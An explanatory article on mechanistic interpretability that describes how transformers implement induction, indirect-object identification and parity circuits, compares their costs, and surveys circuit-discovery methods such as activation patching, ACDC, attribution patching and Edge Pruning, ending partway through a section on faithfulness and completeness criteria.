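# Which circuits transformers learn, and what those circuits cost to run

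## What is a circuit, and what does it cost?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Engineers choose a transformer's layout, but an automatic training procedure sets its numbers, often billions of them, and nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover those steps. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

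A circuit is the set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. Two networks can give the same outputs through different circuits, and one circuit may need more layers, more operations or larger weights than the other. The circuit a network learns affects how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs and, in some cases, how much computing power it needs. It also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, where researchers disagree about whether training favours circuits that compute less.

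### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models Elhage and colleagues examined). The model assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors, one for each position in the text, then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it, so at any point the vector equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so components can use separate directions in it without interfering with one another.

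A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The better the match, the larger the weight a position receives. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Because the weights sum to one, a head cannot directly compute a total.

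The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. It then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

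The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. Each step measures the loss, which is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. It then computes which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little in those directions. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. In effect, weight decay penalizes the parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

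### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues compared small transformers of different depths, with the MLPs removed, to find out what extra layers make possible. A model with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it reproduces how often one token follows another. A single attention layer adds rules of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it attends depends on A and B, while its effect on the output depends on A and C.

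With two layers a more general mechanism appears. Suppose that a text contains the tokens A and B in succession, as when a surname splits into two tokens, and that A then turns up again. The likely continuation is B, even if the model never met the name in training. The circuit that produces it works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies that token's vector forward. The position of B now holds B itself and a record that A came before it.
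2. In the second layer, at the latest A, an induction head computes its query from A. Its keys come from the records that the first head left behind, so the best match is the position whose predecessor was A, and that is the position of B.
3. The induction head copies B from there to the end of the text and raises the logit of B.

The record in step 1 must not overwrite the token already in place. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that the first head avoids this by remapping the embedding of A to a different vector before adding it to the stream. The second head then matches its query against the remapped vector. Step 2 cannot begin until step 1 has finished, because B and the second A share no information at the outset and a head in the first layer has nothing to match on (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*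 (2024) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that one ordinary transformer layer cannot implement the mechanism.

The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. Elhage and colleagues gave their model sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places, so ordinary word statistics can't explain the behaviour. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the finding in a comment that appears with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). He replaced each head's attention weights with the idealised pattern and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost by removing the head. It recovered 99 per cent for the previous-token head and about 65 per cent for the induction head. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added a further 10 points for the induction head. The three steps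 above match on a single token, so they leave about 35 per cent of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

Similar pairs of heads exist in models trained on ordinary text. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes one in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, where head 11 of layer 4 supplies the keys for head 5 of layer 5. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) examines two models with about one billion parameters and a third with about seven billion, of which about one billion are active for each token. It counts three or four induction heads and eight or nine previous-token heads in each model. Halving the threshold for what counts as a previous-token head raises the number of those heads to between 11 and 13, so the size of a circuit depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

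### Mapping, algorithm and circuit

Statements about "what a network does" often conflate its input-output mapping, its algorithm and its circuit, which the induction example helps separate. The input-output mapping specifies which output the network gives for each input, such as B after "A B … A", but not how the network computes it. The algorithm is the procedure for computing that output. In induction, the network records each token's predecessor, finds the position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. The circuit is the set of components that carries out this procedure in a particular network.

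Several algorithms can implement the same mapping. Elhage and colleagues note that models that keep positional information in the residual stream can perform induction in a second way. Roughly, given "A B … A", one head finds the earlier A and retrieves its position, and a second head attends to the next position. Both methods output B.

A single algorithm can also have several circuits. The small transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) had three previous-token heads in its first layer, and each alone was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads in the second layer to achieve better-than-chance accuracy. The previous-token heads were redundant, and the connections between the layers were many-to-many. Seeing little change after removing one previous-token head would therefore not show that the model didn't use the induction algorithm.

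More formal definitions treat the network as a graph. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) use attention heads, MLPs and individual neurons as nodes, connect two components with an edge when the output of one feeds the other, and define a circuit as the subgraph causally responsible for a behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that every such subgraph has its own input-output mapping, which is the mapping the network computes when only the subgraph's components operate. Researchers can therefore test whether a circuit produces a behaviour by checking whether its mapping agrees with the full network's on the relevant inputs.

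Agreement of that kind is a weak requirement on its own. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph that reproduces the model's output on a task, and notes that some trivial graph meets this definition for any number of components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, which values they intervene on and how they score the match. Researchers therefore usually also require that a circuit be small and that the network actually rely on it.

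### Four ways to compute the parity of 16 bits

Costs are easier to define on a task simpler than language, such as computing the parity of a string of bits. The parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The elementary operation is XOR, which takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ. Four circuits for 16-bit strings all compute parity, but their costs differ widely.

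A **chain** XORs the first two bits, XORs the result with the third, and continues to the last bit. This takes 15 operations, and each one after the first needs the previous result. A circuit's depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, and its work is the total number of operations. Both are 15 for the chain. Width is the number of values or units that a circuit needs side by side at one step, and the chain needs only one running value. A transformer could implement the chain by using one layer for each XOR.

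**A balanced tree** XORs the bits in eight pairs, then the eight results in four pairs, then the four in two pairs, then the last two together. The work is still 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, but the depth falls to 4 and the width rises to 8. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that shallow transformer circuits of this type exist for every task in which a finite-state machine processes a sequence step by step. For 16 bits, the paper's construction needs four layers. It also returns the parity of every initial stretch of the string, which takes 15 + 14 + 12 + 8 = 49 combinations, compared with 15 for the plain tree. The chain produces those intermediate parities with no extra work.

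A transformer can compute the parity of 16 bits by counting the ones. An attention head that gives all 16 positions equal weight outputs the average of the bits, k/16, where k is the number of ones. This average has only 17 possible values, from 0/16 to 16/16, and the MLP has to work out from it whether k is odd or even. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a 1986 network by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams that shows how to do this with a layer of 16 threshold units. The first unit switches on if k is at least 1, the second if k is at least 2, and so on. The network adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered units, which gives 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even. For example, three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Liu and colleagues give a full transformer version with one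 layer, one head and, for 16 bits, an MLP of width 128.

**A lookup table** lists all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible strings with their parities, and the parity of a string is found by looking up its row. To store an arbitrary function in an MLP, Liu and colleagues use a layer with one unit for every distinct input, which here means 65,536 units. The depth is small and does not grow with the string, but each additional bit doubles the width. A seventeenth bit adds only one XOR to the chain or the tree, and one threshold unit to the 1986 network.

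No test on 16-bit strings can distinguish the four circuits if each works perfectly. Their differences show when a circuit is incomplete or the inputs change. If the training data contained no strings with 15 ones, a count-based circuit may fail on exactly those strings, but a chain has no such gap because it never represents the count.

The comparison depends on what counts as a single operation. The counting circuit is the shallowest if depth means transformer layers. If an operation can take only two inputs, adding 16 bits takes at least four successive steps, and the tree is no deeper than that addition alone. Depth, work and width are hardware-agnostic, but they still depend on which operations count as basic.

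The single layer also works only for a fixed length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity for strings of every length, and that two layers are the minimum. The proof is based on the number of single-bit changes that would alter the output for an average string. For parity this number equals the length n, because every change alters the output, but for a one-layer transformer it can grow only about as fast as the square root of n. Liu and colleagues' circuit is consistent with the proof because its MLP gets wider as the strings get longer. Under conditions closer to ordinary practice (standard attention, position information that does not depend on the length of the string, no layer normalisation), Kozachinskiy and colleagues' construction for all lengths has four layers.

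Parameter norm is a different kind of cost because it measures the size of the weights rather than their number or arrangement. In the counting circuit, neighbouring counts reach the MLP only 1/16 apart, and the output has to switch between 0 and 1 from one count to the next. Such steep changes require some large weights. Liu and colleagues' bound on the largest single weight grows in proportion to the input length and equals 130 for 16 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) makes the related argument that weight norms rise with the degree of the function, which is the number of bits that must interact at once (16 for the parity of 16 bits).

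However, the norm of a set of weights can change without changing what the weights compute. In an MLP that sets negative numbers to zero, doubling the weights and offsets that lead into a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it changes the norm but leaves every output the same. A fair comparison between circuits therefore uses the smallest norm at which each can perform the task. Work on training dynamics uses a related quantity called circuit efficiency, which is the size of the correct-answer score that a circuit produces at a given parameter norm. It does not measure running time.

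### Quick to run and quick to learn

Running time is how long a trained model takes to answer on a particular device, and none of the costs above determines it alone. A processor that performs one XOR per tick needs 15 ticks for either the chain or the tree. With four XOR units working in parallel, the tree takes five ticks, because the eight XORs in its first level take two. With eight units it takes four. The chain takes 15 ticks on all three machines. An ordinary processor may be fastest with the lookup table, since it can use the 16 bits as a memory address and fetch one bit out of 8 kilobytes. But a neural network that stores the same table would normally compute all 65,536 units for every input.

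Mathematically equivalent computations can take different amounts of time to run. Elhage and colleagues describe each head as adding its own output to the residual stream independently, which suits analysis. Software usually joins the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, which gives the same result and uses the hardware better. They also combine two of a head's matrices into one for clarity, but warn that running a model that way would be "horribly inefficient". With a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions and a head dimension of 64, the combined matrix has 1,048,576 entries, while the two narrow matrices it replaces have 131,072 in total.

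People also call a circuit "fast" when it forms after few training steps, but this is separate from how fast it runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) follows a two-layer model through training, in which one induction head forms several thousand steps later than another in the same layer. Both heads have the same shape, so they take the same amount of compute to run after training.

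Parity is a starker example. A single layer with one head can compute majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros), and like the counting circuit for parity, it starts from the average of the bits. The two circuits require similar resources to run at 16 bits. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, found that transformers reliably learn majority. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that computes parity exactly, but they failed to obtain one by training, under many settings. When they varied the single weight responsible for the average in their exact solution, the loss oscillated so rapidly that even a small error in that weight would have left gradient descent with no useful direction. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) derives the more general result that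 weights that fit a function as sensitive as parity must lie in very steep minima of the loss.

Kövér and colleagues go further and call parity provably unlearnable, because the weights that compute it occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so random initial values almost surely miss them. The theorem concerns initial weights and sufficiently long strings, so it does not rule out learning parity at a fixed length. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to more than 99 per cent accuracy on parity at length 100 in the best of 20 runs, although training was unstable. Their models received the correct running parity at every position as feedback, while Chiang and Cholak's received one label per string. This extra feedback may explain much of the difference in results.

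Of the costs introduced here, only running time requires a named device:

| Cost | What it measures | Depends on the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Operations that must follow one another | No, once the basic operations are fixed |
| Work | All operations | No, once the basic operations are fixed |
| Width | Values or units needed side by side | No, once the basic operations are fixed |
| Parameter norm | Overall size of the weights | No |
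| Learning speed | Training steps before the circuit forms | No, though the duration of a step does |
| Running time | Time the trained model takes to answer | Yes |

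## How is the circuit behind a behaviour found?

Researchers find circuits mainly by intervention, which means changing a value inside the network while it runs and measuring the effect on the output. A model has too many weights to read one by one, even when researchers have access to all of them, and a component that looks relevant may have no influence on the behaviour.

### Activation patching

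Activation patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt resembles it closely but calls for a different answer. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of working out who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose answer is "John". The procedure has three steps:

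1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every component (its activation).
2. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one from the corrupted run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
3. Compare the output with those of the two original runs.

For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers often rescale it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

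normalised logit difference = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the swap. The normalised value is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so this one swap moved the logit difference a quarter of the way to its corrupted value. A value of 1 means the swap had no effect on the logit difference, and 0 means the swap alone was enough to produce the corrupted result.

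Activations can also be copied the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the two directions can give different results. When several heads are redundant, overwriting one of them in the clean run has little effect, but copying the clean activation of just one into the corrupted run can restore the right answer.

Each swap takes one forward pass, a run of the model from input to output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so testing every component takes 156 passes per pair of prompts. Testing every component separately at each of the example's 14 token positions takes 2,184 passes.

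The result also depends on the value that replaces an activation. Some projects use zeros and others use an average over many prompts. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer the activation from another prompt, arguing that zeros and averages can push the model into states that no real input would produce. The corrupted prompt determines which information the swap removes. Changing "John" to "Mary" leaves the sentence with a repeated name, so it can't reveal the components that detect repetition. Using three different names would also remove the repetition.

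### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used such interventions to trace how GPT-2 small performs IOI. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct influence on the output with its influence through other heads, so they developed path patching, which swaps a head's activation only along the direct routes to a chosen receiver. They first chose the final logits as the receiver and found a few heads in the last layers with a strong direct effect. They then made those heads the receiver, looked for earlier heads that influenced them, and repeated the process. At each stage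 they also examined where the new heads attended and what they wrote.

In the order in which the model computes, the main steps in the example are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, supplied by previous-token heads as in the previous section, reach the same result.
2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. They write it into the queries of later heads, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John".
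3. Name mover heads, also at the final word, attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

The longest path runs through four heads in a row (previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover), so the circuit needs only about a third of the model's 12 layers in sequence.

There is separate evidence for each role. The three name mover heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues fed them names directly, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching the S-inhibition heads shifted the name movers' attention back towards "John".

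Two kinds of head in the circuit would have been hard to predict from the task. Two "negative name mover" heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. When they switched off all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because eight backup heads took over the copying. A search that tests one component at a time in the intact model can miss backup heads.

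When Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They computed the averages on sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have retained the information that a name occurs twice. Their account covers only attention, because they left all the MLPs on. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the behaviour.

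The circuit also helped predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the prompt repeats both names. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. An extra sentence about the subject did not have this effect.

### Probing

Probing, a technique that takes less compute, reads activations without changing them. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, store the vectors at some layer, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. This requires one forward pass per example and no corrupted prompts. If a simple probe succeeds on new examples, the vector contains the information in an easily extracted form.

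A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. In the IOI circuit, the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads might carry both the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and a probe could perhaps read off both. Wang and colleagues used patching to test which of the two affects the later heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. The later heads therefore depend on the position.

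A large enough probe could also learn to compute parity from the raw bits of a 16-bit string, even if the model never does. A linear probe reduces this risk, but it can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. Probing is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but patching is needed to test whether the model uses the information.

### Testing the edges one by one

Tracing the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues divided such studies into three stages: choosing a behaviour, prompts and a metric; deciding which components count as nodes in the graph; and patching until only the necessary edges remain. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates the third stage. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when the nodes are heads and MLPs and each head has separate edges into its queries, keys and values.

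ACDC starts at the output and works towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value flowing along the edge with the value from the corrupted prompt, and measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting output and the full model's. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

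One test case was the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five component types in their circuit.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues tried it on two tiny transformers with known circuits, and it recovered both perfectly when it patched with zeros but did poorly with corrupted activations. On IOI, it found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds. It missed them entirely when the metric was the logit difference, because these heads work against the right answer and removing them improves the score. In one case, the order in which it tested edges also changed the result.

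The other drawback is the amount of compute required. Each test takes a forward pass, so the number of passes grows with the number of edges. Code Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges at this level of detail.

### Estimating every effect from gradients

Attribution patching replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. Training already relies on an efficient method, the backward pass, for computing how a small change in any internal value would change the output. If a component's activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric changes by roughly the size of the move multiplied by the slope. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to connections. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

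score(u → v) = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · gradient of the metric at v's input

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. As a small example, let u's output be (2, 1) in the clean run and (1, 1) in the corrupted run, and let the gradient be (0.5, 4). The score is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 0.5, so patching the edge should lower the metric by about half a point. The second entry adds nothing, despite its steep slope, because it does not differ between the prompts.

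Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge using gradients from a single backward pass. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), it needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total, whereas testing every edge of GPT-2 small individually could take 32,000 forward passes. To turn these scores into a circuit, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies EAP to a non-transformer language model, sorts the edges by score and uses a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a target performance. For 32,000 edges, the search takes about 15 further tests.

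In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that EAP identified known circuits better than ACDC. This surprised them because EAP only approximates the intervention that ACDC performs. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

EAP's estimate is wrong when the slope at the clean value differs from the average slope between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose a metric rises in step with an activation until both reach 1, then stays flat. Moving the activation from a clean value of 2 to a corrupted value of 0 lowers the metric by 1, but EAP gives a score of zero because the slope at 2 is zero. KL divergence causes a similar problem because in the clean run it compares the model with itself, so it is at its minimum and every gradient is zero. EAP therefore needs another metric, such as the logit difference.

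EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean value. In the example, five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the distance of 2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduces the method and reports that any number of points above two gave circuits of similarly high faithfulness on three tasks. It uses five, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP, but the method still takes very little compute.

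The same paper notes that EAP-IG's scores do not accurately estimate the effect of patching, even though the circuits it finds perform well. The scores separate most of the important edges from the rest, but a single score is weak evidence about its edge.

### Learning which edges to keep

Both approaches judge edges separately, though an edge may matter only in combination with others. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*) searches for the whole set of edges at once. It keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. An edge carries its clean value at 1, its corrupted value at 0, and a blend of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while driving most masks to zero. Each mask is then rounded to 0 or 1, and the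 edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

The residual stream holds only a running sum of component outputs, so Bhaskar and colleagues replace it with a list of the separate outputs. Each component can then have a separate mask for each output it reads.

On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 small that was as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. The method also ran faster than earlier ones on 100,000 examples. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to Code Llama-13B, which is over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True", with either an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt. In both settings they removed more than 99.96 per cent of the edges, and the resulting circuits still matched the full model's performance.

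The edges shared by the two circuits made up 62.7 per cent of the smaller one, and each circuit worked well in the other's setting, so the model appears to use much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. It is less clear how the model evaluates the expressions, because a circuit with 0.04 per cent of the 3.88 million edges still has about 1,550. Bhaskar and colleagues found a pair of heads that seems to combine an operator with its two operands, even when the first operand is a long bracketed expression that the model may not have evaluated yet. They suggest that the model guesses the value of the bracket and checks it later, which would let it do sequential steps in parallel, but they have not tested this.

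Edge Pruning still needs a corrupted version of every prompt. Seth and colleagues' toolkit includes two methods that don't need corrupted prompts. IBCircuit trains a mask, as Edge Pruning does, by default for 1,000 passes through the data. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both forward through the network.

### Reusing a search

All of these methods start over for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a single program to do the pruning for twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small. At each step the program removes a batch of edges, removes every edge that leaves one component, or stops. It is rewarded for making the circuit smaller and penalised if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka gave it only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, to keep the number of choices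 manageable.

Khadka compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviours, seven of which were not in the original training. The target faithfulness score was 0.9, on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and a circuit whose output probabilities equal the full model's scores 1. For four of the behaviours, the table gives the number of edges in each circuit and, in brackets, the number of forward passes needed to find it. EAP-IG needs only a few passes to score the edges.

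| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | 3,000, just below target | 290 (2,446) |
| Naming a country's capital | 113, score only 0.72 (5,171) | 3,000, score 0.89 | 650, score 0.89 (2,364) |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. EAP-IG used by far the least compute and did well where a behaviour depended on a few strong connections, but elsewhere it needed most of the candidate edges. MechRL neither found the smallest circuits nor used the least compute, as Khadka acknowledges. Its circuits in the comparison also required about 40,000 passes of extra training for each of the seven new behaviours, more than ACDC used on any behaviour. The frozen program works without that training but finds larger circuits. Its initial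 training took about 600,000 passes, so it would have to handle roughly a hundred behaviours to use fewer passes overall than ACDC, based on ACDC's average in the comparison.

The experiment adds evidence that gradient scores can miss edges that matter. A circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score would have left out between 30 and 50 per cent of the edges that MechRL kept, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours. Khadka had to leave out induction, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required a candidate set of around 16,000 edges. The induction algorithm has three steps, but the connections that carry it out in this model are spread very widely.

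### Changing the units

Finding the right heads and MLPs does not explain what each of them computes. Single neurons are often no easier to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Two lines of work therefore change the units that make up a circuit before looking for one.

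The first method leaves the model unchanged and trains a more readable substitute for part of it. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. It has many more internal units than the MLP, but only a few are active at once. These units, called features, tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used such features to build attribution graphs. For a given prompt, the nodes are the active features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes directly to another or to the output. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the contributions linear, so they can be added together.

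Attribution graphs have produced circuits for a range of behaviours in deployed models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, lists the method's limitations. The graphs do not fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. Connections between features are too noisy to read across all inputs at once, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. A more basic concern with any substitute model is that a circuit made of its learned features may partly reflect the substitute rather than the original model.

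Gao and colleagues took the second route in November 2025 and trained transformers to be easier to interpret from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They reduced the share of weights allowed to be non-zero over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons. Most of the models have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code.

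Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations each, such as ending a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss, with all other nodes fixed at their average activation. These nodes are individual neurons and single entries of the vectors that heads and MLPs read and write, so their counts are not comparable with the counts of edges between whole heads in the table above. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models of equal overall quality.

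The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Removing the circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the model depends on them.

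A second circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Because the signal is averaged, it should weaken as the list gets longer. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the full model did fail on long nested lists. It also made errors when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, as the circuit implied. Input-output tests on short lists would not have revealed either weakness.

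Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability, partly because ordinary chips gain little from zeros scattered among the weights. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon,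 worked less well. They describe these results as preliminary, and the dense model in both experiments had only four layers.

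## How far can a discovered circuit be trusted?

Different search methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour, so researchers need to test the circuits they find. A circuit that passes the usual tests can reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off in a particular way. However, other circuits may be able to reproduce it too, and the model may also rely on components outside the circuit that was found. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that both problems are common.

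### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria to evaluate their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference, so F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit operates normally.

**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's:

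faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

For IOI the gap is 0.46 and the full model scores 3.56, which gives the 87 per cent mentioned earlier. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common normalised version:

faithfulness score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Here F(∅) is the result for an empty circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit outperforms the model and is negative if it does worse than the empty circuit. Both versions are averages, so they can hide failures on particular inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary prompts.

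**Completeness** means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism, C₁ and C₂. Either copy is enough for a logit difference of 4, and without both it is 0. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of what the model has. To detect this, researchers remove the same set of components, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and compare the results:

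incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A circuit's incompleteness is the difference between its score and the model's score after the same set K of components is removed from both. It should be small for every K within the circuit. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, the circuit is empty and scores 0. The model still has another circuit, C₂, and scores 4, so the incompleteness is 4.

**Minimality** means that the circuit has no unnecessary components. For every component v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v important:

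minimality score of v = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

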